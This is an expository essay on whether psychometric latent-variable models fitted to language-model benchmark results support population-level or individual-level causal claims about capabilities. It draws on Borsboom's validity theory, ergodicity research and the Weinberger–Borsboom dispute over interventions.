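# Individual-level and population-level causal claims about the capabilities of language models

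## Test scores, latent variables and the language model as examinee

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental attributes, such as intelligence or extraversion, with tests. Psychologists developed its statistical models for people, but researchers now fit them to the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some draw causal conclusions from the results. These conclusions take two forms that sound alike. "Models with more reasoning ability score higher on this test" is a population-level claim about what makes examinees differ from one another. "This model's reasoning ability produced this answer" is an individual-level claim about what happens within a single examinee.

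Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, uses the example of asking which number continues the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Suppose a hundred language models attempt this question, and the ones that do well on other reasoning questions more often give the right answer, 21. That is some evidence that the models differ in something that matters for the question, but it doesn't show how any one of them got to 21. A model that added the last two numbers would get the same mark as one that had memorised the sequence, which is the Fibonacci series and is all over the internet.

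### Items, scores and latent variables

An item is one question in a test. A score is the number given to an answer, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and an examinee's score on the whole test is the total or the percentage correct. Machine-learning researchers call their tests benchmarks, and these have the same parts. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse a table with a row for each of 1,348 language models, a column for each of 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language tasks, and a 1 or a 0 in every cell. "Correct" can mean whatever the tester is looking for. For example, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) counts a safe response as correct.

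Scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. A language model that does well on logic puzzles will usually do well on arithmetic too. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model assumes in order to explain this. The one-factor model assumes a single latent variable, written θ, for all the tests in a battery:

E(X_ij | θ_i) = λ_j θ_i

Here X_ij is the score of examinee i on test j, expressed in standard deviations above or below the average, and θ_i is the examinee's position on the latent variable, also in standard deviations. The left-hand side is the expected score of examinees at that position. The factor loading λ_j measures how strongly test j is linked to the latent variable. With a loading of 0.7, examinees one unit above average on θ are expected to score 0.7 standard deviations above average on the test, and examinees two units above average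 are expected to score 1.4 above. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) point out in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that this is formally a regression with an unobserved predictor. A general factor is a single latent variable on which every test in the battery loads.

A regression on an unobserved variable can be tested if we assume local independence, which means that scores on different tests are unrelated among examinees with the same θ. Any correlation in the whole group must then come from differences in θ, and the loadings determine its size. If two tests have loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, and θ has a variance of 1, the tests must correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With ten tests, the one-factor model must account for 45 correlations with only ten loadings, so it can easily turn out wrong.

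The table of 1,348 models includes an example of local independence failing. One BIG-Bench Hard task, Navigation, has 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". Luo and colleagues accounted for each language model's overall performance and each item's difficulty, then mapped what remained, placing each model closer to the items it did unexpectedly well on. The "Yes" and "No" items formed separate clusters. So language models with the same overall performance still differ in which group of items they do unexpectedly well on, and one latent variable does not explain all the correlation among their answers.

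The straight line of the factor model suits continuous scores. For an item that an examinee gets either right or wrong it makes less sense, because a line eventually predicts probabilities above 1. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that deals with single items, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. In the two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P(X_ij = 1 | θ_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

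The parameter b_j is the item's difficulty, the position on θ at which an examinee has a 50% chance. The parameter a_j is its discrimination, the steepness of the curve around that point. In the plain words of *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), an item with high discrimination sharply separates stronger from weaker models. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. Examinees at θ = 0.5 get it right half the time, those one unit higher 82% of the time and those one unit lower 18% of the time. Cut the discrimination to 0.5 and the last two figures become 62% and 38%, so the item says much less about who is stronger. (Some authors, Luo and colleagues among them, write the curve with an item's easiness, which is the difficulty with its sign reversed.)

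A plain percentage correct gives every item equal weight. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) argues that ability estimates from the two-parameter curve can improve on it, partly because they give less weight to items that separate models poorly, as items with a wrong answer key often do. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, discrimination (how well an item separates models) varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. The estimates can also be fragile, because evaluations of language models have far more items and far fewer examinees than a typical human dataset, which has thousands of test-takers. In the same paper, the 25 items from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, that discriminated most in one fit kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination in a second. Adding prior assumptions that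 pull extreme estimates inward raised the figure to 68%.

### Reflective and formative models

Everything so far is description. The step towards causes begins with the direction of the arrow between the latent variable and the scores.

In a reflective model, the attribute causes the scores. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of dominance, measured with questionnaire items such as "I would make a good military leader". People who are already dominant are more inclined to agree. In a formative model, the scores define the attribute. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and neighbourhood. A raise increases a person's status, but the higher status doesn't cause the raise. In the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), Borsboom suggests calling the formative case indexing rather than measurement, since the choice of indicators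 is a matter of convention and usefulness.

A leaderboard average over ten benchmarks is an index in this sense, because adding an eleventh benchmark changes, by definition, what the average stands for. Principal component analysis also summarizes the scores, using the weighted sums that preserve the most variation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how computer scientists have used it to turn benchmark results into "capability vectors". Despite that name, the procedure cannot separate a capability from the results that reflect it, because it has no term for measurement error. Confirmatory factor analysis is more demanding because the researcher must commit to a structure in advance and then check, as *AI Cartography* (2026) explains, whether any covariance remains after accounting for the latent variable.

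Even a reflective model that passes this check may describe nothing real. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the analyst treated the outcomes as answers to test items. The data fit the Rasch model (the curve above with the same discrimination for every item) perfectly, although there is no coin-tossing ability. Good fit also does not establish whether the attribute would be continuous or categorical, because a factor model with five continuous variables implies the same means and covariances as a model that sorts people into six discrete types. Covariances alone therefore cannot distinguish the "Big Five" personality factors from six personality types.

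### The realist account of validity

If fit is not enough to make a test a measure of reasoning, *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers another criterion. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. This realist account of validity broke with a literature that focused more on what test scores mean and what they correlate with.

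Borsboom's dissertation shows why validity should require causation and not just correlation. Height and weight correlate at about 0.8, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. The loudness of thunder tracks the intensity of lightning almost perfectly, since both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but an instrument that records thunder does not record lightning. Correlations also depend on the sample. If a set of rods are all the same length, a metre stick's readings cannot correlate with length, even though the stick works properly. A causal condition handles all three cases, and it counts the stick as valid because its readings would differ if the rods' lengths did.

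Taken literally, though, the account's two conditions are permissive enough that many reasoning benchmarks would count as valid tests of a language model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in it. Parameter count certainly exists, and increasing it tends to raise scores. Kearns finds that the latent capabilities in ordinary factor models of benchmark results are often stand-ins for it. Showing that a benchmark tests reasoning requires evidence of a separate attribute that has its own effect on scores.

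The causal condition is about variation. According to Borsboom, validity requires only that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores. It does not require that John's intelligence caused John's score, a claim Borsboom rejects because intelligence is defined by differences between people. Validity is thus a population-level claim. But according to the 2004 article, researchers should look for evidence in "the processes that convey the effect of the measured attribute on the test scores". Those processes occur inside individual examinees, and in people, psychologists mostly have to infer them from the outside.

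### What a language model is

A language model in the current sense is a computer program trained to predict the next word in a text. As Kearns notes, nearly all of them are neural networks built on a design called the Transformer, and the largest have billions or possibly trillions of parameters. These parameters, also called weights, determine what each part of the network computes, and they stay the same from one question to the next unless someone trains the model further.

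The network first splits a question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text (for example, from a name to a later pronoun), and neurons, small units that transform the numbers at each position. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete.

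Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, and unlike the weights, they differ for every text. A researcher who has the weights can record any activation while the model processes an item. The researcher can also overwrite an activation and let the rest of the computation continue, or remove a part's contribution, which is called ablation. A component is any part the researcher can alter separately in this way: an attention head, a neuron, or a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of activations.

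Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on a passage of text, compares its predictions with the actual next tokens and shifts all the weights slightly to make the actual tokens more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually add further training, for instance on examples of good answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. The seed is the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so the same training procedure with a new seed produces different weights.

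### What counts as an individual

It is usually clear where one human examinee stops and the next begins, but an individual language model can reasonably be defined in at least three ways. It could be one fixed set of weights. It could be a whole training run, in which case the checkpoints are the same individual at different ages. Or it could be a family of models that share a design or an ancestor, like a lineage in biology.

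The table of 1,348 language models follows the narrowest of these. It has separate rows for two variants of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that differ only in their later training. Their total scores differ by 17 correct answers out of 5,761. On one task of 250 items, about humorous changes to names, they got 109 and 113 right. Luo and colleagues sorted the items by correct answer and found that one variant is ahead by about 30 percentage points where the answer is A, and the other by about 35 where it is C. Closely related models can evidently work quite differently even when their scores are similar, so the two rows are not just one examinee counted twice. But an analysis that treats related models as independent draws from a population overstates the evidence. *AI Cartography* calls this problem pseudo-replication and corrects for it statistically.

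From here on, "individual" means a model instance, which is one language model with one fixed set of trained weights, unless stated otherwise. A model instance is the closest match to a person sitting a test on a given day, and it is also what researchers work on when they alter a model's components. Training with a new seed produces a new individual, but copying the weights file does not, so a million people who chat with the same release are all dealing with the same individual.

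Freiesleben doubts that the realist account can work for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Freiesleben would rather define each capability by its relations to other capabilities and to tasks, and leave open whether anything inside the model corresponds to it. A realist could cite interpretability research, which tries to work out what the components of a network do, but Freiesleben finds its results too narrow so far. They concern things like the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or the addition of numbers, and nothing as broad as reasoning.

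That complaint concerns the scope of the evidence, but researchers can at least obtain such evidence for models. They can routinely rerun a model instance on the same item with one part of its computation switched off, which nobody can do with a person. Can access to a model's internals supply the individual-level evidence that test realists lack for people?

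## Why a model of differences between examinees does not describe any one of them

Test scores cannot supply that evidence on their own, whether the examinees are people or language models. A latent variable model that fits a group's scores explains how the members differ, but not what happens inside any of them. Borsboom and colleagues make the fullest argument for this in a 2003 article on intelligence and personality tests. They start by asking where the randomness comes from when a model gives an examinee a 70% chance of getting an item right, a question that psychometricians rarely answer explicitly.

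### Two readings of one probability

Suppose John's intelligence is two standard deviations below average, and the model's probability of a correct answer to "2 + 2 = ..." is 0.70 for someone at that level. On the stochastic subject reading, the 0.70 describes John, who would get the item right 70% of the time if he could answer it repeatedly. On the repeated sampling reading, it describes the population of people at John's level, 70% of whom are certain to get the item right and 30% of whom are certain to get it wrong. Chance only determines which of them the researcher draws, and John might be one of those who always fail.

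Ordinary test data look the same either way. If a thousand people at John's level each answer once, about 700 will be correct on both readings. To tell the readings apart, a researcher would need many answers from John alone, with no memory of the earlier ones, and psychometricians have had to imagine brainwashing him between attempts. (With a language model this is easy, since it can start every attempt afresh.)

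Local homogeneity connects the two readings. It is the assumption that the same latent variable model holds within each individual and between individuals. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1993 proof that it doesn't follow from the other assumptions of a latent variable model. A researcher who wants to use it has to assume it separately, and nobody can check it directly in people.

### Einstein's intelligence

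Each reading has its own causal claim. The population-level claim is that differences in latent position cause differences in expected answers. Borsboom and colleagues think this claim is defensible because it meets the usual conditions for causation. The two differences occur together, the difference in position comes first, and without a difference in position there is no difference in expected answers. They admit that researchers can seldom identify the latent variable except through the scores it is meant to explain.

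The individual-level claim is that John's position on the latent variable causes John's answers. Here they object that a cause has to covary with its effect. Striking a match can cause a house to burn down because the state of the match changes and then the state of the house does. But in the standard model, which deals with people who each take a test once, John's position θ is a constant. It never changes, so nothing about John can covary with it, and the model therefore gives it no causal role within him. (The philosopher Naftali Weinberger has since argued that a variable cannot cause differences between people without acting within them.)

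We judge what would have happened if a person had been less intelligent by comparing that person with others. This weakens the reply that a cause doesn't have to vary, as long as things would have gone differently if it had. For example, "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower on an IQ test" sounds true. Borsboom and colleagues rephrase it as "If Einstein had had John's level of intelligence, he would have scored lower". Our evidence for this is that people at John's level do score lower, so we are comparing Einstein with John. We also accept the claim if we replace John with a fruit fly, but only because we know how fruit flies behave. We have no idea what it would mean to alter Einstein's mind in that way.

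The model does support a counterfactual about sampling. If the researcher had drawn someone with a lower position instead of Einstein, the score would have been lower.

It is a mistake to infer from a model of differences between people that general intelligence is a force inside Einstein. This is the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. For example, genes may account for 90% of the variation in height in a population, but this doesn't mean that 90% of your height is due to your genes. Similarly, if school grades predict 30% of the variation in success at college, it doesn't follow that 30% of the exams you passed were predictable from your grades. According to Borsboom and colleagues, even a thousand successful replications of the general intelligence model would not establish that general intelligence helped produce Einstein's answers. They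 leave open that some other conception of intelligence, backed by a different kind of evidence, could have a causal role within a person.

They also describe what might happen when Einstein has to continue the Fibonacci series after 8. He reads the item, holds the numbers in working memory, tries out some rules, suddenly sees the right one and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but not general intelligence.

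The story alone is weak evidence. A piston-by-piston account of how a car climbed a hill needn't mention horsepower, yet horsepower is a property of that car. Intelligence may likewise be shorthand for the details. Borsboom and colleagues reply that shorthand works only if it stands for the same process in every case, as it does with a thermometer, where one physical process produces every reading. John and his nephew Peter could be equally intelligent and fail the same item for different reasons, John because he has trouble remembering series of patterns and Peter because he has trouble imagining rotations. If intelligence is shorthand for whatever process led to a person's answer, then the claim that intelligence caused the answer is trivially true and uninformative. The same difficulty arises with two language models that both get the Fibonacci item right, one by adding and the other from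 memory.

### Height and exchangeability

An attribute can still have effects within a person. Borsboom and colleagues accept the statement "If Einstein had been taller, he could have reached the upper shelves" as reasonable because we know how to change Einstein's height for this purpose. Platform shoes would let him reach whatever a taller person can reach.

Exchangeability is the condition that an individual moved to another's level on a variable would respond as that other individual does. A child and an adult with dwarfism who are equally tall are exchangeable with respect to height. Nobody has shown that people are exchangeable in this way with respect to intelligence. Einstein's abilities may be organised so differently from John's that bringing him to John's level would change essential parts of how he thinks.

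A model can fit the differences between people well without fitting most of those people. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations in which the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his colleagues created artificial people with different internal structures, so that one person's scores over time followed a one-factor model, another's a two-factor model, and so on. Molenaar's group then fitted a factor model to the differences between these people's scores at a single time point. A model with only one or two latent variables fitted excellently, even when most of the people had some other structure.

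Suppose that scores on two tests correlate from day to day at 0.8 for each person in half of a group, and at −0.2 for each person in the other half. If everyone has the same long-run averages and the same amount of variation, a researcher who tests them all on one day will find a correlation of about 0.3, which is accurate for the group but not for anyone in it. The simulations show that a model can fit the differences between people well with almost any mixture of structures within them, but they don't measure how much those structures vary among real people.

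### Three kinds of construct

Borsboom and colleagues sort psychological attributes, or constructs, by how the structure within individuals relates to the structure between them.

A construct is locally homogeneous if the same latent variable model describes both differences between people and changes within each person over time. States such as arousal, anxiety or mood might be like this. You may differ from your half-asleep self in the same way that you differ from someone else who is half asleep now. If so, your possible states are exchangeable with other people's, and a researcher can use differences between people to test hypotheses about processes within them.

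A construct is locally heterogeneous when individuals have different internal structures even though one model fits the differences between them. For example, psychologists have debated whether positive and negative feelings are two ends of a single scale or two separate scales. It could be one scale for some people and two for others, though both sides tend to assume that the answer is the same for everyone. If it varies, "positive feeling" could still be used to compare people, but a model of the differences between them would not show how any one person's feelings work.

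A construct is locally irrelevant if the latent variable explains differences between individuals but no variation within any of them. Suppose extraversion were completely stable and you answered an extraversion questionnaire every day for a year. Your answers would vary only through random error, and the errors on different items would be unrelated. A factor analysis of those answers would find no extraversion factor, even though extraversion might perfectly explain why your answers differ from your neighbour's. Borsboom and colleagues regard such a latent variable, if it is real, as an emergent property of the population. It must still arise from processes in individuals, since nothing else could produce the differences.

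Following a person over time is therefore not enough to find those processes when an attribute is stable. Researchers also have to model the steps that lead to an answer and work out what differences between people those steps would produce. Borsboom and colleagues mention work by the psychologist Susan Embretson in which a single latent variable emerges from many distinct cognitive processes. So a general factor in the differences between people is not evidence for or against a single general process within each person.

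### Ergodicity

Molenaar brought a more general version of the problem into psychology with *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), where "idiographic" means concerned with the individual case. He borrowed the concept of ergodicity from thermodynamics. A system is ergodic if following one member for a long time gives the same statistics as looking at all the members at one moment. Particles in a gas are the standard example.

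Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, explain the two conditions a psychological process has to meet to be ergodic. The first is stationarity, which means that an individual's statistics (averages, variances, correlations) stay the same over time. Learning usually violates this condition. Students learning calculus will probably be more frustrated at the start than later, so it matters when the researcher measures them. The second is homogeneity, which means that the same model, with the same statistics, holds for every individual.

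Homogeneity requires people to have the same averages as well as the same effects. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a researcher who finds that a drink reduces anxiety by the same amount in everyone he follows. He then surveys a large group on a single evening and finds that the people who drank more are more anxious. The effect of a drink is identical in everyone, but people differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are, and in the survey these differences outweigh that effect.

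Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a group of typists takes two tests, one scored for speed and the other for accuracy. The typists' long-run averages have a variance of 9 on each test and a covariance of 7.2 between the tests, because skilled typists are both faster and more accurate. Each typist's scores also vary from day to day around that typist's own average, with a variance of 1 on each test and a covariance of −0.5, because anyone who hurries makes more mistakes. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which here equals the covariance divided by the variance because the two tests have equal variances.

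| Comparison | Variance of each test | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between typists' long-run averages | 9 | 7.2 | 0.80 |
| Within each typist, from day to day | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Pooled | 10 | 6.7 | 0.67 |

The pooled row is the sum of the other two, and it is what a researcher would find by testing a large group of typists once each. The single-day correlation of 0.67 is a weighted average of the correlation between typists, with a weight of 0.9, and the correlation within typists, with a weight of 0.1. Because people differ from one another much more than they vary from day to day, the negative relationship within typists barely affects the pooled correlation, even though it holds for every typist in the study. If a coach relied on the 0.67 and told a typist to speed up to improve accuracy, the typist would make more errors.

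Every typist in this example has the same day-to-day correlation, and the process is stationary, meaning that nothing changes over the long run. The differences between the typists' averages are the only reason it isn't ergodic. If all the averages were the same, the first row would be zero, and testing everyone once would give a correlation of −0.50, the same as following one typist over time.

This means an ability test can hardly ever be fully ergodic, since people usually give one because examinees' averages differ. The same is true of a benchmark for ranking language models. For tests, it is more useful to ask whether correlations within individuals have the same structure as correlations between them.

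### Following people over time

To test whether a model of differences between people also describes each individual, researchers need many measurements of each one. For a language model, training checkpoints can provide these. In *The Big-5 as States*, Borkenau and Ostendorf (1998) had 22 students rate themselves every day for 90 days on 30 markers of the Big Five personality factors, which had been found by comparing people with one another. For each student, the researchers calculated how the items correlated across the days. When they averaged these correlations over all the students, the resulting factors substantially matched the Big Five, but the factors for individual students matched less closely.

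Molenaar and Campbell later returned to individual structure in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*. According to the summary of their findings in Godman and Bellander's *Latent Variables, Psychological Constructs, and The Prospect of Scientific Kinds in Psychology*, one person's answers might need a single factor and another's three, and an item that measures one factor in comparisons between people could belong to a different factor within a person. With 22 students, the study can't establish how common each pattern is, but it does show that the average within-person structure can look like the Big Five when many of the individual structures don't.

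*Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* found that a five-factor structure fitted well both between and within people in three samples with 1,041 participants in total. The two levels did agree, but the multilevel models that researchers use for this purpose normally estimate one within-person structure for the whole sample. Such a model can fit well even if individuals' structures vary a lot around the shared one.

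In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) used six existing datasets, mostly on mood and anxiety, in which each person had given dozens or hundreds of measurements. For nine pairs of variables, they calculated the correlation within each person over time and the correlation across people at each round of measurement.

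In four of the nine comparisons, the average correlation within individuals roughly matched the correlation across the group. All four involved positive and negative feelings, each in a different sample, and the two figures were within 0.08 of each other. In the other five they differed, sometimes by a lot. In a sample of 78 people who reported on themselves four times a day for a month, depressed mood and loss of pleasure correlated at 0.75 across people but at 0.47, on average, within them. The sample combined patients who had anxiety or depression with healthy volunteers, which probably increased the correlation across people.

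Fisher and colleagues' main result is that correlations varied two to four times as much across individuals as across groups. This ratio is less informative than it looks because the "groups" were the same people on different occasions, so their correlations had little reason to vary. The spread across individuals is more informative on its own. The correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure had a standard deviation of 0.23 across individuals. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, so most of the spread seems to reflect real differences between people. The standard deviation was still 0.22 after Fisher and colleagues removed the influence of each report on the next. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that a few people showed a negative correlation between fear and avoidance,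 so they tended to avoid things less when they were more afraid.

Those studies rely mostly on people's reports about themselves. In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) ran a similar study of cognitive ability, which is closer to what benchmarks test. They paid 101 adults aged 20 to 31 to do the same nine tasks in a laboratory about a hundred times each, over roughly six months. Three tasks tested perceptual speed, three tested episodic memory (such as recalling lists of words) and three tested working memory (such as keeping track of four changing digits). The participants also did the tasks before and after the hundred sessions, under conditions that allowed a proper comparison between people.

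For each person, the researchers compared a table of correlations across days with the table of correlations across people. They used a divergence measure that is zero for identical tables and grows as substituting one for the other loses more information. If a person's true structure had been the same as the structure between people, sampling error would have produced a divergence of about 0.85. The average divergence was 5.90. Even for the person who came closest, the 95% confidence interval (1.93 to 4.03) was entirely above 0.85.

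To put 5.90 in context, Schmiedek and colleagues altered the table of correlations between people in two ways and measured how far each version diverged from the original. Making the three abilities uncorrelated gave a divergence of 0.80. Making them perfectly correlated, so that a single general factor accounted for everything they had in common, gave 11.36. The typical individual, at 5.90, was therefore further from the group structure than the version with no general factor was.

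The general factor was also weaker within people. An index of how evenly the nine tasks share their strongest common dimension, which has a maximum of 3, was 2.93 between people and 2.08 within them. Much of the within-person factor came from practice, which improves performance on many tasks over the same months. When the researchers removed these long-term trends, the within-person index fell to 1.06.

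They then tried to predict each person's score on one task from their scores on the other eight tasks that day. With practice trends removed, predictions based on correlations across people were, for almost every task, no better than assuming the person would perform at their own average. Predictions based on that person's own correlations did better. So knowing that people with good working memory also tend to be good at recalling lists doesn't tell you whether someone who is having a good day on working memory will recall more words than usual.

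The averages again agreed better than the individuals. Schmiedek and colleagues fitted a model with three abilities and a general factor above them to the average table at each level, between people and within them. At both levels the working memory factor had a loading of 1.00, making it indistinguishable from the general factor, even with practice trends removed. Episodic memory loaded on the general factor at 0.54 between people and 0.71 within them. Perceptual speed was less consistent, with a loading of 0.27 between people and 0.55 within them, but −0.06 once the trends were removed.

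A hundred days of practice also changed how the tests correlated. Before the training, the working memory factor correlated with reasoning on a separate intelligence test at 0.82 to 0.96, depending on how fast the items appeared, and afterwards at 0.50 to 0.68. The between-person structure also shifted, with a divergence of 4.15 between the first and last test sessions. This is not much smaller than 5.90, so repeated testing can considerably reshape a correlation table by itself. But it probably doesn't explain the main result, because the within-person structures were even further from the later group structure (9.77) than from the earlier one.

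We should expect some divergence because different things vary at the two levels. Genes differ between people but are constant within a person, while the weather changes from day to day but is much the same for everyone in a city. Schmiedek and colleagues also suggest that people change strategies, or that on stressful days they keep up their effort only on the tasks they like. They couldn't test the second idea because they had no data on motivation for each task.

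### What can still cross from one level to the other

Researchers can still learn about individuals from groups. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues, Adolf and Fried point out that ergodicity may hold after a researcher accounts for the ways in which people differ. For example, once we subtract each typist's own average, the correlation is −0.50 for all of them, so a finding about one applies to the rest. Adolf and Fried add that random assignment can partly account for such differences by design. Because a drug trial assigns the drug at random, doctors can interpret the difference between groups as an effect within the average person, provided the effect is stable over time. A particular patient may not resemble the average person, however, as the students' personality ratings showed.

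In the more recent *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024) accept that researchers generally can't infer a statistical pattern within individuals directly from one between them. But they note that we know smoking causes cancer, a process within individuals, largely from comparisons between people. They propose formulating a theory precisely enough to derive its predictions at both levels, then using data from both to rule out theories that get either one wrong.

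For typing, such a theory could have two parts: practice makes a typist faster and more accurate, and hurrying makes any typist less accurate. It predicts that speed and accuracy correlate positively across typists and negatively within each typist, and a researcher could reject it if either correlation were absent. By contrast, Borsboom and Haslbeck think the theory of a general intelligence factor explains why the items on IQ tests tend to correlate positively, but not why John answered one of them correctly.

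## The dispute over whether a cause of differences must act within individuals

Borsboom distinguishes causes of differences between people from causes that act within a person. On his view, general intelligence (g) may cause differences in test scores across a population even if it plays no part in producing John's answers. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger rejects this distinction in *If Intelligence is a Cause, It is a Within-Subjects Cause* (2015). Borsboom sets out Weinberger's argument and replies to it in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015). The dispute also bears on whether claiming that a capability causes score differences between language models commits anyone to a prediction about what would happen if we altered one of the models.

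### From the population to the person

Weinberger and Borsboom both use the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which causal claims are claims about interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond. Pearl writes this as do(X = x) to distinguish it from observing that X has the value x. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because many of them smoke, but handing out lighters to non-smokers wouldn't give them cancer.

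The one-factor model gives the expected score of examinees observed at a certain position on the latent variable. Someone who interprets the model causally adds that putting examinees at that position would have the same result:

E(X_ij | Θ = θ_i) = E(X_ij | do(Θ = θ_i))

Here Θ is the latent variable. On a test with a loading of 0.7, changing Θ by one unit must therefore change the expected score by 0.7 standard deviations. Borsboom accepts this equation, but the dispute is over who has to change when someone sets Θ.

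According to Borsboom, Weinberger starts from the principle that a cause in a population must be a cause in at least one subpopulation, then applies it to a subpopulation of one person. On this argument, anyone who believes that g causes test scores must also accept claims such as "if we changed John's g, his test scores would change as the model predicts".

Simple arithmetic supports part of this. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a unit (a person, a plot of land, a piece of equipment) as the difference between the unit's response with the treatment and its response without it. The average effect is the mean of these differences. If coaching raises the average exam score by two points, at least one student must gain from it, because the average couldn't rise if nobody gained. But half the students could gain six points while the other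 half lost two, and the average gain would still be two. The arithmetic therefore shows only that g acts within at least one person, not necessarily within John. Borsboom reads Weinberger as needing the stronger claim of local homogeneity, which is that the same model holds within people as between them.

In a note, Borsboom also questions the step from subpopulation to person. He cites Holland (1990), a paper on the two readings of probability in item response theory, for the point that the subscript i in a psychometric model may refer to a subpopulation, such as everyone at John's level, rather than to a person. If people who always pass an item replace some of those in the group who always fail it, the group's success rate can rise from 70% to 80% without anyone's answer changing. Mueller and Pearl (2021), in *Personalized Decision Making*, likewise distinguish a specific individual from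 a subpopulation resembling that individual.

I find it hard to see this as a complete escape, though.

The argument against Weinberger's conclusion works only if replacing the members of a group counts as an intervention on g. If the group keeps the same people, its average can change only when at least one of them answers differently, so Weinberger's conclusion still follows.

### Changing John or changing everyone else

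Borsboom's main reply is that a person's position on a latent variable only describes where they stand relative to other people. An IQ of 115 means that a person scored one standard deviation above the population average. Scanning John's brain or genome wouldn't help anyone check whether his IQ is "really" 115, because the number compares him with others. The same is true of his position on g. If g has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, "John's g is 1" means only that 84% of people are below him. John also has a raw score, say 40 items correct, which doesn't depend on how anyone else did, but the latent variable has no equivalent of that score.

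Smoking is different. "John smokes" would be true or false even if John were the last person on Earth, so an intervention that makes him a smoker has to change John. But there are two ways to carry out do(g_John = 0) when his g is 1. One is to lower John's intelligence. The other is to leave John alone and make the rest of the population more intelligent. If the population's mean on the old scale becomes µ and its standard deviation σ, John's new position is

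g*_John = (1 − µ) / σ

With µ = 1 and σ = 1, this is 0. The test scores must also be relative, but psychometricians routinely standardize them anyway. On a test with a loading of 0.7, the population's average rises by 0.7 standard deviations, so John's standardized score falls by 0.7 even though his answers are unchanged. The model predicts the same fall for someone whose g drops by one unit.

Borsboom thinks we reason this way whenever we treat a rank as a cause. Vincenzo Nibali wore the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first, and he wouldn't have worn it if he had finished second. We can imagine him finishing second by supposing that he rode more slowly or that somebody else rode faster. But if everyone except John died, the claim that John would score lower with a lower g would become meaningless, because there would be no differences left for g to describe.

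*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* (2022) proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. By that standard, whether raising everybody else's intelligence is a legitimate intervention on John's g depends on the effect being studied. Changing John's own intelligence and raising everybody else's are both suitable for studying John's standing. Only changing John's own can reveal anything about how he comes to answer an item, because raising everybody else's does not change him.

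Borsboom claims only that someone who interprets the model causally isn't logically committed to the within-person reading. He doesn't find the purely relative reading desirable, plausible or sensible, and he doesn't think it can support the way psychologists use these factors. Psychologists who look for genes for intelligence or study the effect of antidepressants on depression are interested in what happens within people. Nobody would be satisfied with an antidepressant that improved a patient's relative position by making everyone else more depressed.

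He also points out that Weinberger's argument need not hold outside Pearl's framework. In the philosopher Patrick Suppes's theory, for example, a cause is roughly an earlier event that makes the effect more probable, as long as no third event accounts for the association. A cause of differences between people fits easily into such a theory, but Holland objects that it describes average behaviour and cannot represent a cause's effect in a particular case.

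### Whether an attribute can be a cause

Weinberger and Borsboom both allow that g could be a cause of something, but Holland's 1986 paper rules this out. Holland holds that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment can be causes, a view that he and the statistician Donald Rubin summed up in the motto "no causation without manipulation". He accepts "She did well on the exam because her teacher coached her" as a causal claim, since the teacher might not have coached her. He takes "She did well on the exam because she is a woman" to mean only that women do better than men on the exam, because being a woman is an attribute, and he argues that a unit whose attribute changes is no longer the same unit. On this view, "g causes test scores" also describes only an association.

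Holland's own discussion of smoking suggests a reply. In 1957 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that smoking might only be a sign of genetic differences that also affect the risk of lung cancer. Critics answered that cancer rates rose with the amount people smoked and were lower among those who had stopped. Holland takes these answers as evidence that people can smoke more or less, and so that smoking can be a cause. Whether a variable is an attribute or a possible treatment thus depends partly on whether someone can change it, which may differ between people and machines.

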